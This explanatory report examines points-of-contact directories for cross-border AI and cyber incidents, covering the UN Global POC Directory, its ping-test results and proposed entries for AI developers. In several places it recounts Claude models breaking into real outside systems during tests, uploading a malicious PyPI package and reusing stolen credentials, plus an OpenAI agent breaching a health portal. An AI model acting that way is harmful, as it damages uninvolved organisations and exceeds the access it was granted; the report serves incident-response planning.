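# Points-of-contact directories for international AI incident coordination

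## What a points-of-contact directory is and what it is for

Computer incidents often begin in one country and cause damage in another, and the person who first learns of one may not know whom to tell in the other country. A points-of-contact directory addresses this problem by listing the people or offices that states or organisations have designated to send and receive messages about incidents. Each of these people or offices is a point of contact (POC). The directory has rules on who may appear in it, who may see it and how its managers keep it up to date.

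Nearly all the working experience with points-of-contact directories comes from cybersecurity. The largest so far is the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory (the Global POC Directory), which opened in May 2024 and deals with the security of information and communications technology (ICT). AI companies and the governments that oversee them have more recently faced the problem these directories are meant to solve.

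Even reaching an affected organisation can be difficult. The AI developer Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had identified all three incidents by 24 July 2026 and sent word to the organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them and was still trying to reach the third.

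### Hotlines, databases and reporting duties

A hotline is a direct line between two parties, usually for use in a crisis. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three for cyber incidents. Under the joint statement that the White House released, one would link the two countries' computer emergency response teams, another would use the existing line between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the third would connect the White House and the Kremlin.

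Lines like these serve the two countries that own them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hotlines for the Digital Age* (2023) raises the question of what everyone else does when critical systems are under attack that seems to come from the far side of the globe. Connecting every pair of the UN's 193 member states would take 18,528 separate lines, whereas a directory with 193 entries lets any listed state find any other. But a directory doesn't provide a line between them. The 2023 United Nations paper that set out the elements of the Global POC Directory limits it to contact details and requires two contacts to agree on a channel before they exchange anything confidential.

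An incident database collects accounts of incidents so that people can learn from them. One example is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and covers alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Such a collection is useful for spotting patterns across hundreds of cases, but it is little help to someone who needs to reach the victim of an ongoing incident.

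A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about an incident, generally by a deadline. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Contact through the UN directory is instead voluntary and between governments. An authority that has just received a report may discover that the people in danger live abroad, and can then use the directory to find a contact in that country's government.

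### The parties, and the two kinds of contact

Different offices deal with cross-border incidents, and they tend to have their own networks. Foreign ministries handle what an incident means for relations between governments. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), also called computer emergency response teams (CERTs), do the technical work of analysing attacks, helping victims contain them and restoring systems. Many countries have a national CSIRT, and the teams have a long-standing international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Police forces have a separate 24/7 Network under the Convention on Cybercrime for pursuing offenders and evidence. The UN's contacts, whom the Institute for Security and Technology distinguishes from both networks, are the people a state calls to alert another government that an incident is of serious national importance.

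AI incidents involve newer parties. National AI authorities are government bodies with a legal or assigned role in AI oversight, including regulators and AI safety or security institutes. They can be the first to know of an incident. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported one that arose in its own testing of a Claude model. AI developers, the companies and laboratories that build advanced models, hold the technical records. The victim might be a hospital, a software company or a government department.

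The UN directory connects only governments, but developers and most victims are private. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history of the UN talks, records that China and the United States were among the states that raised concerns about proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts. A warning from a developer in one country to a company in another may therefore have to pass through two governments or travel outside the directory.

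States may name both a diplomatic and a technical contact in the UN directory if they are able to. The diplomatic contact tries to prevent misunderstandings and lower tension, and can take an incident to more senior officials if necessary. The technical contact requests or provides information and help, and the national CSIRT is often the natural choice for this role. Under the 2023 UN paper, contacts communicate with their counterparts of the same type in other countries, and each country is encouraged to coordinate between its own two contacts.

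The Institute for Security and Technology gives the example of a ransomware attack in which criminals shut down health services by disabling their computers, then demand payment. The technical contact in the victim's country might send a counterpart abroad the network addresses of the machines behind the attack and ask for help switching them off. The diplomatic contact would tell the other country's foreign ministry how serious the situation is and what the victim's government expects in response. Sometimes the receiving country lacks the technicians or police to act quickly. The institute argues that the conversation is still valuable, because a government that hears "we are trying" has less reason to assume complicity than one that hears nothing.

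Two contacts per country is a simplification. The PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* quotes a 2021 report in which an earlier UN working group also mentioned contacts for policy and legal exchanges and for incident reporting. Most incidents do not require diplomats. If two CSIRTs can clean up an infected server themselves, a call between foreign ministries may only make the incident look more serious than it is.

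### Why cyber diplomacy adopted the idea

The UN treats its directory as a confidence-building measure (CBM), a voluntary step states take to reduce the risk of misreading one another. Modern CBMs grew out of the Cold War, when states worried that one side would mistake a harmless military movement for the start of an attack. A typical CBM is giving advance notice of a large military exercise. CBMs don't require states to disarm or to trust each other very much.

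Computer intrusions offer many such occasions. In February 1998, while the United States was threatening air strikes on Iraq, somebody began breaking into American military networks. The traffic seemed to come first from Harvard University and then from other universities in Utah and Texas. Investigators could not tell where the attacks started or how many people were behind them. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the Deputy Defence Secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton early in the search that these might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in northern California and a teenager in Israel who was directing them. The National Security Archive dates the episode, which investigators named Solar Sunrise, from 1 to 26 February.

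A directory would not have solved that case. Two of the culprits were in the United States, and a denial from Baghdad would have carried little weight in Washington that month. A known technical contact in Israel might have shortened the search, though that is a guess. The case does show that, at a tense moment, a capable government can seriously consider whether the work of teenagers is an act of war. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, says in *Cyber/ICT Security* that digital technology has considerably increased the potential for misperception because states struggle to establish who did something and what they meant by it.

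Diplomats responded by applying traditional confidence-building measures to cyber threats, which is how the White House's *FACT SHEET* describes the 2013 agreement with Russia. The OSCE adopted its first 11 measures for ICT that same year and added five more in 2016. OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes all 16 as non-binding, although every participating state has made a political commitment to them. At the UN, a group of government experts mentioned national contacts for ICT crises in 2013. A successor group proposed a directory of them in 2015, and one opened in 2024.

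The 2021 UN report called the naming of national contacts a confidence-building measure (CBM) "in itself". This modest claim is plausible, because a state that has named an office in advance, and whose officials have answered a few routine messages, has given others some reason to think it will respond in a crisis.

Officials also need to know that replying is safe, since they may fear that a polite answer to a complaint about an attack will count as an admission. According to the 2023 UN paper, acknowledging a message does not imply agreement with its contents, and telling a state that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act does not in itself imply that the state is responsible. A government can therefore ask another for help without accusing it, and the other can reply without conceding anything.

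A points-of-contact directory is meant to clear up misunderstandings, so it does not work on a government that is content to let attackers operate from its territory. The Institute for Security and Technology, which favours the UN directory, concedes that a list of contacts will not immediately change the calculations of such states.

### What AI adds

The victim or a security firm is usually the first to report an ordinary intrusion, because the attacker, who knows most about it, wants to stay hidden. With an AI accident, the first report may come from the developer, which has the logs and may be the only party that knows its model acted. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had noticed anything. Anthropic itself found the incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after its rival OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models. The earliest incident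 dated from April, and by September Anthropic had counted four.

A directory is more useful for AI incidents than for ordinary hacking because the party that knows what happened may be willing to share that information. A developer responsible for a break-in might still withhold it out of concern about lawsuits and its reputation, which a directory does not address.

Even a cooperative developer may see only part of an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of escalation rules on ten incidents and variants of them. They identified a class of cases in which the developer observes the triggering event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model helping with a weapon, but cannot see the harm, which happens outside its systems. The people harmed may not know that an AI model was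 involved. Someone has to connect the event to the harm, and the people who know about each may be in different countries.

A developer may not be able to predict who the victim of an incident will be. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company the model had not targeted. The code sent that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to gain further access. Anthropic did not disclose where the affected organisations were, but anyone in the world can download from PyPI. Another 2026 incident did cross a border. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

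The two cases also differ in intent. At least three people behind Solar Sunrise meant to break in. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither the company nor any state had ordered a real break-in. Still, to the victim, an unexplained intruder working from foreign servers looks much like espionage. Partly for this reason, American and Chinese officials have discussed warning each other when an autonomous system does something that could be mistaken for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

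A state would also say "our AI did it by accident" if its spies had done it on purpose, so a diplomatic warning alone is unlikely to persuade a suspicious government. The technical contact will probably have to back it up with logs that the other government can check. Those logs belong to the developer, so a government has to be able to reach the developer before it can be much help to another government.

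Existing cyber contacts could handle a good share of AI incidents without any new list. An organisation broken into by an AI model can sensibly call its national CSIRT first, as it would after any other break-in. But these contacts are badly suited to other cases. One of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues used was the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which generated roughly 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. No network had been breached, and it is hard to see what a CSIRT would do about it. The right office might be a media regulator, a data protection authority or the police, and a foreign government would need to know which one to contact.

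Whether a directory helps in any of these situations depends partly on which offices it lists, who runs it and who can see it. It also has to be kept up to date, because people change jobs and an entry that was right in January may be wrong by June. Its users need a shared idea of when an incident is serious enough to raise abroad, and a message format that a stranger in another time zone can understand and act on. The directory also depends on participation, which in a voluntary scheme means persuading enough governments to name a contact and to have that person answer.

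## How a directory is built: who is listed, who runs it and who can see it

The UN took almost eleven years to turn the idea of national contacts into a working list. The experts' 2013 report suggested that states consider exchanging contacts, mainly to improve communication in a crisis and support early warning. The 2015 proposal called for contacts at the policy and technical levels. These were only recommendations, and no UN office began keeping a list.

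The decision fell to the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a UN body on ICT security that met from 2021 to 2025. Its delegates had different ideas of what the contacts would do. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022) reports that at a March 2022 session, Colombia asked for a platform with a 24/7 system, Ghana for a multilateral hotline, and Russia for a regulated global mechanism to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Other states hesitated over the whole project. Dominioni's history of the talks mentions early worries, from the United States and China among others, about the UN's capacity and budget, overlap with existing networks, and sovereignty. Later in 2022 the OEWG agreed to create a directory but put off nearly every other decision about it.

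States discussed the details at a meeting that December. According to the PIR Center, Russia proposed sending requests about an incident to the technical contact only if there were no tensions between the two states. Diplomats would presumably have handled requests made during tensions, which could have delayed the engineers in the most dangerous cases. A group of 12 states, including Australia, Brazil, Germany and Singapore, wanted the directory to count as operational once 50 states had named a contact. It also expected the manager, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), to need more money, whereas Russia saw no need for any. Iran's *Functional equivalence as an essential element for effective functioning of POCs* (2022) made training and technology for developing countries a precondition, on the grounds that some contacts would otherwise be unable to do the job.

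The OEWG settled most of this in mid-2023 with the rules in Annex A of UN document A/78/265. The rules include no minimum number of states and no special route for tense periods. States wanted the directory in operation as quickly as possible, with training to run alongside it. On 8 January 2024 UNODA invited every member state to nominate contacts by email. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG Secretariat issues call for PoC nomination* gives 15 April as the target date, although UNODA accepted nominations on a rolling basis. The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The contacts held their first meeting the same day.

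### Lessons from older directories

During the negotiations, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, studied how existing directories worked. *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Dominioni, 2023) says nobody had done this before. Dominioni first compared ten directories and networks from arms control, cybersecurity and policing, and interviewed people who worked with them. The ten included the cyber contacts of the OSCE and the Organization of American States (OAS), Interpol's cybercrime contacts, and the national contacts for the Biological Weapons Convention. UNIDIR then asked all UN member states what they wanted from the new directory.

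All ten directories exist so that contacts can communicate, and in six, contacts also help one another with operational, technical or legal problems. In five, contacts send reports to the secretariat, the office that manages the list. These jobs need different people, because a contact who may have to help stop an attack should be reachable at night, while an official who compiles an annual report can keep office hours.

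Interviewees complained most often about out-of-date contact details. Dominioni ranked six problems from most to least common and, for each one, drew a good practice from the interviews.

| Problem | Good practice |
|---|---|
| Contact details go out of date | Ask states for updates regularly, or set a time frame for sending them |
| States lack the skills, money or political will to set up a contact | Offer training and technical help, and explain what the contact is for |
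| Contacts do not respond | Engage with them regularly, for example through test messages |
| Contacts leave without a handover, or are too junior to get things done | Tell national authorities what the contact's functions are and which languages the job requires |
| States fear a cyberattack on the list, or find the website awkward | Invest in a secure platform that is easy to use |
| An update arrives from an unfamiliar sender | Check it with the foreign ministry or the state's mission to the UN |

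The study did not assess how effective the ten directories were, so these practices are advice from experienced staff. They are sensible, but nobody has shown that following them helps a directory handle incidents better. Such a comparison would be difficult because, as Dominioni also found, secretariats often had no data on whether their members used the list.

The survey ran from August 2022 to March 2023, and 41 states answered. Of these, 39 considered a global directory important, and 31 wanted it to contain both diplomatic and technical contacts. Most thought that naming a contact should remain voluntary. They also preferred an online list on an existing UN site, with a secretariat that would send reminders and have dedicated staff and budget. All 41 wanted the secretariat to maintain the directory, but fewer than half wanted it to provide training.

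Russia answered the survey, but China and the United States did not. The only African respondents were Malawi, Mauritius and South Africa. The states that replied were probably the ones most interested in having a directory, so their near-unanimous support is weak evidence of what other states wanted. The preference for leaving training out of the secretariat's duties may also be unrepresentative, because the developing countries that would benefit most from training made up a small part of the sample. The final rules did ask the UN Secretariat to develop an online tutorial and further e-learning courses.

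### What a state submits

Under Annex A, a state may nominate an institution as its contact or a particular official who works there. The entry can include:

- the name of the institution
- a telephone number and an email address
- the official's name and title, if the state has chosen a person
- the language or languages in which the contact works.

States may write their entries in any of the UN's six official languages, and the rules encourage them to add an unofficial English translation. They can send corrections at any time.

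None of these fields is compulsory. In *German Input to Background Paper on a Global Points of Contact Directory* (2022), Germany asked for a required minimum, such as an email address and a telephone number, with names, postal addresses and institutional affiliations optional. The adopted wording is looser and would allow an entry with no telephone number. A foreign official with an urgent problem at night would then have to rely on somebody reading email.

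Dominioni recommended naming an office because individuals go on leave and change jobs. This seems right for an emergency list, but a name also helps. Contacts who know each other from a UN meeting may find it easier to speak frankly, and a caller who knows whom to ask for is less likely to get stuck at a switchboard. A good entry would probably give the office's shared number and mailbox, followed by the official's name.

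States also disagreed about which kinds of office belonged on the list. Malaysia suggested adding police contacts. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Statement for the informal, intersessional meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (2022), from a coalition of more than 150 technology companies, warned against duplicating the networks that incident response teams already had, and recommended starting with diplomats. Many national CSIRTs could already find one another, which supports the concern about duplication, but a list of diplomats alone would leave a foreign ministry to track down the right technicians in the middle of an incident. Annex A allows diplomatic and technical contacts but does not provide for police contacts. It encourages states to reuse the people they have already named in regional directories.

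Each state chooses which ministry or agency to list, as was the case in all ten directories that Dominioni examined. A country could therefore name its AI regulator or AI security institute as its technical contact, although Annex A suggests an agency responsible for ICT security. There is no separate field for listing a different office that deals with AI.

### The manager and the website

UNODA runs the website, issues logins and checks every six months that the contacts answer. Contacts call or email one another directly rather than through UNODA, so it has no automatic record of how often they do so or whether it helps.

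In December 2021 Japan suggested having one country in each region manage the contacts and update the list instead, according to Digital Watch's *Confidence building measures (CBMs)* (2021). That would have spread the work, but a state on bad terms with its regional coordinator might have been reluctant to send it anything, whereas rivals can more easily accept a UN office.

Managing a directory is fairly cheap. The secretariats in Dominioni's study had an average of two people on the task, usually alongside other duties. Only four of the ten had a dedicated budget, and three of those budgets came from voluntary contributions, which can stop. States probably bear the greater expense, because each has to keep somebody available to answer.

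Only governments can access the directory, while the public gets a page with a general description of it. A state requests login details from UNODA through its mission to the UN in New York. The rules offer access to states "wishing to participate" but don't specify whether a state must list its own contact before it can look up others, or how many people in a government may have a login. Some of the older directories give each official a personal login, and others give each state a single password for several offices to share. A shared password helps a duty officer find a number quickly but makes it harder to tell who has viewed the list.

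Such directories normally restrict access, as nine of the ten in the UNIDIR study do. The exception is a UN list of national contacts on small arms, which anyone can read online. ICT4Peace (2022), a civil-society group, saw no security reason to withhold basic contact details from registered organisations outside government. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord also asked for access.

A more open list would help a company that has discovered an incident abroad and does not know which foreign office to call. It would also help an impostor, who could use the names to send a convincing false alarm. One compromise would be to publish each office's name and general mailbox but keep officials' names and direct lines behind the login. The small arms list suggests that governments can tolerate some publicity, but a false message about small arms paperwork is less dangerous than one about an attack on a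 power grid.

### Limits on use

Several rules in Annex A restrict what contacts can do, though the annex does not list forbidden uses. Contacts should keep confidential messages off the website, pass information to third parties only by mutual consent and, preferably, record what they have exchanged.

The consent rule could slow the response to an AI incident. Suppose a government learns through the directory that a model from one of its companies has broken into a foreign hospital's computer systems. Only the company can check the model's logs, but the government should not forward the details without the sender's agreement. The sender would usually have good reason to agree, and could save time by stating in its first message which outside parties may see the information.

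The rules do not entitle any state to an answer, and each government decides how to respond and what to disclose. Annex A also ties the directory to the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs.

Dominioni's history records that some states also objected to using the directory for a "political assessment" of what other states do online. In March 2024, Russia's delegate similarly said that confidence-building measures in general should not serve as a tool for biased assessments or for punishments such as sanctions, according to a machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024). Annex A does not prohibit these uses. A state that has written to another through the directory can still accuse it in public, although it would be expected to keep their correspondence confidential.

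### Three regional designs

The UN drew on directories that regional bodies already had. The OSCE keeps its list in a restricted section of an existing website, and its members have procedures for communicating in a crisis. At the March 2024 session, Kazakhstan's delegate said the country had used the OSCE's portal to ask another state for information about a cyber incident. The delegate did not say what came of the request, but this one case shows a state using a directory for its intended purpose.

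The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) is a security forum in which South-East Asian states meet outside powers, including China, Russia and the United States. Its directory can include police contacts, which gave Malaysia and Singapore the idea of including them in the UN's directory. Iran credited several of its proposals to an "ASEAN Directory", probably the ARF's. Under the ARF's rules, only participating countries can see the list. Each country may list several agencies under one function, one agency for each function, or a single coordinating office for everything. It can also state a preferred channel for first contact.

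This flexibility would suit AI incidents, because countries divide responsibility for AI in different ways. A government could list a media regulator for deepfakes and a CSIRT for break-ins, or send every caller to one coordinator. But callers would have to work out each country's arrangements, possibly in a hurry, and a coordinator would add a step before the message reaches anyone who can act.

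The OAS approach relies mostly on policy officials. Its members have agreed to name a policy-level contact for discussing cyber threats in the hemisphere, and another in the foreign ministry for cooperation and dialogue. These contacts are well placed to calm a dispute between governments, but they would need help from a national CSIRT to deal with the malicious software.

Cuba argued in 2021 that regional measures could not serve as global models because each region has its own characteristics. Many states belong to no regional body with a directory. Under Annex A, two members of the same regional organisation can use either its directory or the UN's, and any other pair can use the UN's. UNODA may look into regular updates between the UN list and a regional one, but only if everyone who contributes to the regional list agrees.

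### How FIRST admits a team

Governments decide who represents them in these directories. Annex A gives UNODA no role in assessing whether a state's chosen office is competent. It is hard to imagine governments accepting a UN official's judgment of their agencies.

FIRST, the association of incident response teams, is more selective. A team needs two existing members to sponsor it for full membership. A sponsor visits the team to see how it works, including how it protects sensitive information, and FIRST's board then decides on the application. This takes longer than emailing UNODA, but members know that another team has checked the newcomer.

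FIRST admits company teams as well as national ones. South Korea suggested in 2021 that states use the association for communication, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord named it among the networks the UN should build on. An AI developer's security team could apply to join, as a bank's or a software company's can. Membership would give it trusted contacts for a break-in or a theft of model weights. It would be less helpful if a model gave dangerous biological advice, since incident response teams do not specialise in biology.

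Requiring sponsorship could leave gaps in a global directory, because a new team in a country with few connections may struggle to find two members willing to vouch for it. Such countries are often the hardest to reach in an incident. The UN's open approach gives better coverage but leaves some uncertainty about who will answer a call.

### The dispute over company contacts

The Netherlands suggested at the March 2022 session that private-sector contacts could be useful. Germany favoured starting with states and perhaps adding regional organisations, companies, academics and civil society after some experience with the directory. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord wanted the UN to consider contacts outside government wherever their expertise would help.

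Others wanted to keep the directory for governments. Iran's paper proposed making it available only to member states. Russia (2022) argued that confidence-building measures are above all a way to build trust between states, and that meetings with non-governmental organisations would be better spent on technical questions. According to Dominioni, China and the United States were cautious about giving non-governmental actors specific roles in general, not only as contacts. Those roles included a part for companies in securing supply chains.

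The two sides partly had different purposes in mind. If the directory is meant to keep two governments from misreading each other, there is a good case for leaving companies out. A company cannot say whether its government ordered an attack, and a foreign ministry may not want a business to be the first to hear its suspicions. If the directory is meant to stop the damage, leaving companies out is hard to defend, because they run many of the affected systems and often have the best evidence. The case for including them is even stronger in AI incidents, because the developer holds the logs.

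The cautious states largely prevailed. The directory remained intergovernmental, and in 2024 the OEWG added a general measure on partnerships between governments and the private sector. Its final report in 2025 listed the involvement of non-state actors in confidence-building only as a proposal with varying levels of support. Lists of AI developers' contacts will therefore probably have to start outside the UN directory, or as national lists that governments keep for their own use.

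### Sample entries

Russia has said publicly that it nominated its Ministry of Foreign Affairs as its diplomatic contact and its national computer incident centre, which is also its national CSIRT, as its technical contact. The example below, for an invented state, uses the same arrangement and the fields in Annex A.

| Field | Diplomatic contact | Technical contact |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cyber policy unit | National CSIRT |
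| Official's name and title | Head of the cyber policy unit | None; the duty officer answers |
| Telephone | Ministry duty line, open day and night | CSIRT emergency line, open day and night |
| Email | The unit's shared mailbox | Shared mailbox for incident reports |
| Working languages | French and English | English |

The UN has no equivalent form for companies. The second sample is a suggested form for an AI developer, with the UN's fields at the top and additions below.

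| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and team | An AI developer's incident response team | Takes the caller past customer support |
| Official's name and title | Head of incident response, with a deputy | Gives the caller someone to ask for if the duty officer cannot help |
| Telephone and email | Duty line and shared mailbox | Keep working when staff leave |
| Working languages | English and Japanese | Tell the caller whether to find an interpreter |
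| Incidents covered | Break-ins by the company's models, stolen model weights, dangerous misuse | Prevents the team from turning away a report that is not a conventional cyberattack |
| Powers | Can search logs, suspend accounts and restrict a model | Tells the caller what to ask for |
| Secure channel | An encryption key, which the caller confirms by telephone | Protects logs and victims' details |
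| Home government contact | The national AI authority and the national CSIRT | Gives foreign governments an official route as well |

The "powers" field is worth filling in accurately. A contact who can only open a ticket for another department may still be useful, but a caller with an attack in progress needs to know about this limit from the start.

Someone also has to vouch for a company's entry. If an update from a state looks suspicious, the directory manager can check it with that state's mission in New York. A company has no mission, so its home government could confirm that the entry is genuine, or two organisations already on the list could sponsor the company, as FIRST members do. Government confirmation is simpler where a national AI authority already deals with the developer. Sponsorship would be more useful in countries that have not yet assigned an office to deal with developers.

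## How entries are kept correct

A directory entry can become incorrect without the directory's manager noticing. For example, an official may move to another post without a handover, and the successor may not know the entry exists.

Offices can also change their names and responsibilities. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. After a change like this, the old email address may forward messages for a while and then stop. The new office may also no longer handle the incidents the government listed the old one for.

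An accurate entry can still be useless if a spam filter catches messages from unfamiliar foreign senders, or if five people share a mailbox that none of them is assigned to read.

Staff changes are a particular problem for small governments. Vanuatu's delegate raised this in July 2026 at a session of the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN body that has taken over work on the directory. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the delegate said the same few officials often run all of a country's channels, including the UN directory, the 24/7 network under the UN's cybercrime convention, the links between CERTs and any regional arrangements. One resignation could therefore leave several lists out of date at once. Vanuatu asked for consistent contacts across the channels, where national structures allow it, and for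 continuing training that accounts for staff changes.

In what Dominioni calls vertical directories, contacts send scheduled reports to the secretariat, which can ask for updated contact details at the same time. The UN directory is closer to the horizontal type, in which contacts mostly deal with one another. Many contacts will have no incident to discuss for months, and an address that no longer works can stay on the list until somebody needs it, so the manager has to check the entries for errors.

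### The UN's ping test

The name "ping test" comes from computer networking, where a ping measures how long a very small message takes to get a response. Six of the ten secretariats in Dominioni's study ran exercises or checks of some kind, but only a few used ping tests. The UN's version works as follows:

1. UNODA emails every diplomatic and technical contact from an address that it keeps for the directory.
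2. Each contact has 48 hours to confirm receipt.
3. If a contact does not reply, UNODA sends a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, to the state's mission in New York. The letter gives the result so that the state can correct its entry if necessary.
4. UNODA repeats the test every six months.

The 2023 United Nations rules set the 48-hour deadline, and UNODA used it in its account of the second test. Dominioni's history of the talks gives 24 hours for the first test. Either UNODA set a shorter deadline that time or the 24-hour figure is a mistake.

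The first test took place on 10 June 2024. A message to delegates in July, in Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*, mentioned the test and described the directory as "fully operational". Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reports that most states had named contacts and taken part, but gives no figures.

UNODA gave more detail about the second test, which it sent on 10 December 2024. A UNODA official reported the results below to delegates in February 2025, according to a transcript published by Digital Watch.

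| Result of the December 2024 test | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts who replied within 48 hours | 179 of 281 | 64% |
| Contacts who replied late | 22 of 281 | 8% |
| Contacts who did not reply | 67 of 281 | 24% |
| States where every contact replied | 46 of 112 | 41% |
| States where some contacts replied | 46 of 112 | 41% |
| States where no contact replied | 20 of 112 | 18% |

The figures for contacts add up to 268, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. The transcript appears to be machine-generated, so the software may have transcribed a number wrongly. If none of the 13 replied, the share without a reply would be 28%.

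An email to one contact chosen at random would have had a little under a two-in-three chance of an answer within two days, which is mediocre for a government with an urgent message. Writing to everyone listed for the state would have had an 82% chance of getting at least one reply, but that figure includes late replies. A reply from a diplomat may also be little help to a technician. UNODA did not break the results down by type of contact, so it is unclear whether foreign ministries or technical agencies were slower to answer.

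Job changes probably do not explain most of the silence, because the oldest entries were only 11 months old and many were newer. It seems more likely that many of the messages reached a working mailbox, where a filter caught them or somebody saw them and did not think a test was worth answering. Some of those contacts might have replied in a real emergency.

UNODA apologised for testing so close to the Christmas holidays, which could have reduced the number of replies. However, delegates had some warning, which may have had the opposite effect. Digital Watch's *Dedicated stakeholder session* (2024) records that states heard about plans for a December test at a UN meeting on 4 December, six days before UNODA sent it. UNODA has since said it will not announce the exact time of future tests, to make them more like real messages.

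In the same briefing, UNODA asked contacts to save its address so that tests would not end up in junk mail. This should improve the response rate, but it makes the tests less realistic. A filter that lets UNODA's messages through could still block the first email from a CSIRT. Tests would be more realistic if some came from other contacts in the directory, or from an address that nobody had saved.

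The OEWG's 2025 final report called for regular ping tests to continue. At two tests a year, three more were due by June 2026. Comparing their results with December 2024's would help show whether the letters to missions work, especially in the 20 states where nobody answered.

### How often to test

A calculation shows why the interval between tests matters. Suppose that 30% of contacts change each year at a steady rate and that every test finds and repairs every fault. The 30% is a guess and doesn't come from a real directory, but officials on three-year postings would change at about that rate.

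With yearly tests, every entry is right just after a test, and 30% are wrong just before the next one. The average over the year is about 16% wrong, slightly more than half of 30%, because errors build up fastest at the start, when more entries are still right and can go wrong. With half-yearly tests, the average falls to about 8%.

The share of entries still correct *t* years after a test is 0.7^*t*. The average share correct over an interval of *T* years is (1 − 0.7^*T*) ÷ (0.357 × *T*), where 0.357 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.7. The average share that is wrong is 1 minus this result.

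Many exchanges depend on two directory entries being correct. The sender uses the recipient's entry to send the first message. A cautious official who receives an alarming message from a stranger will then look up the sender's country in the directory and call the listed number to check that the message is genuine. The results below assume that the manager tests all entries on the same day and that the two countries' staff changes are unrelated.

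| Time between tests | Entries wrong on average | Entries wrong just before a test | Call-back works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16% | 30% | 71% |
| Six months | 8% | 16% | 84% |
| Three months | 4% | 9% | 92% |
| One month | 1.5% | 3% | 97% |

Going from yearly to half-yearly tests makes the biggest difference. Monthly tests would be better still, but busy officials might start ignoring 12 messages a year. The UN's interval looks reasonable for a directory of this size, if states correct the faults the tests find.

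The benefit of testing depends heavily on repairing the faults it finds. If half-yearly tests lead to the repair of only half the faults, uncorrected entries accumulate from one round to the next until an average of about 21% are wrong, and a call-back works only about 62% of the time. This is worse than yearly tests with every fault repaired. A manager with limited time would therefore probably do better to chase the contacts who did not answer the last test than to send another one sooner.

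Following up with states takes work. UNODA's rules call for "every effort" to contact the authorities of a state that does not reply, but only the state can supply the correct details. A few of the secretariats in Dominioni's study hired temporary staff for large tasks such as updating the whole list. Dominioni also reports a suggestion to improve the update system with cooperative states first, in the expectation that others will follow.

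### Reconfirmation and expiry dates

A ping test checks only that somebody answers. In scheduled reconfirmation, the contact is asked whether the whole entry is still correct. This can catch a telephone number that changed while the email address stayed the same, or an official's name that should have been removed a year ago.

Under a measure that OSCE states adopted in 2013, governments are to update their cyber contacts' details every year and report any change within 30 days. The OSCE's secretariat also runs communication checks. This combination makes sense because officials who forget to report a change within 30 days can correct it in the annual update, and the checks can reveal entries that are still out of date.

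The UN's rules do not ask states to reconfirm entries that seem correct. In July 2026, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate encouraged all states to update their information regularly. Tonga's delegate said the country was working to make its participation "complete and current". UNODA could add reconfirmation to the present system with little change, by including each contact's details in the test email and asking for corrections with the reply.

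Trusted Introducer, which lists and accredits incident response teams, mainly in Europe, requires teams to review their details at set intervals to stay accredited. Teams have a practical reason to comply, because accreditation is a sign to other teams that they can rely on an entry. States don't lose a comparable benefit if they neglect their entries in the UN directory.

An expiry date warns readers about an old entry even if the manager does nothing. The best-known example is security.txt, a small file that an organisation puts at a standard location on its website to tell outsiders where to report security problems. RFC 9116, the 2022 internet standard for the file, requires at least one contact and an expiry date, and recommends a date less than a year away. A researcher who finds an expired file knows to treat the information as out of date.

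Expiry dates suit a system with no central manager, such as millions of separate websites, but they have two weaknesses. An organisation may forget to renew a file whose contact still works, which could put off someone with an important warning. It may also have software renew the date automatically, in which case a current date doesn't show that anyone reads the mailbox.

A directory with a manager could avoid both problems by showing the date each contact last replied to a test or confirmed their entry. A caller who sees that the technical contact replied last month and the diplomatic contact hasn't replied for a year knows which to try first. AI developers could publish the same information on their websites, though a date from an outside tester would be more convincing than one from the company itself.

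### Shared addresses and silent contacts

Listing a role with a shared mailbox and telephone number, as in the sample entries above, prevents many faults. In Dominioni's survey, states slightly preferred including an office's general email address over a contact person's own.

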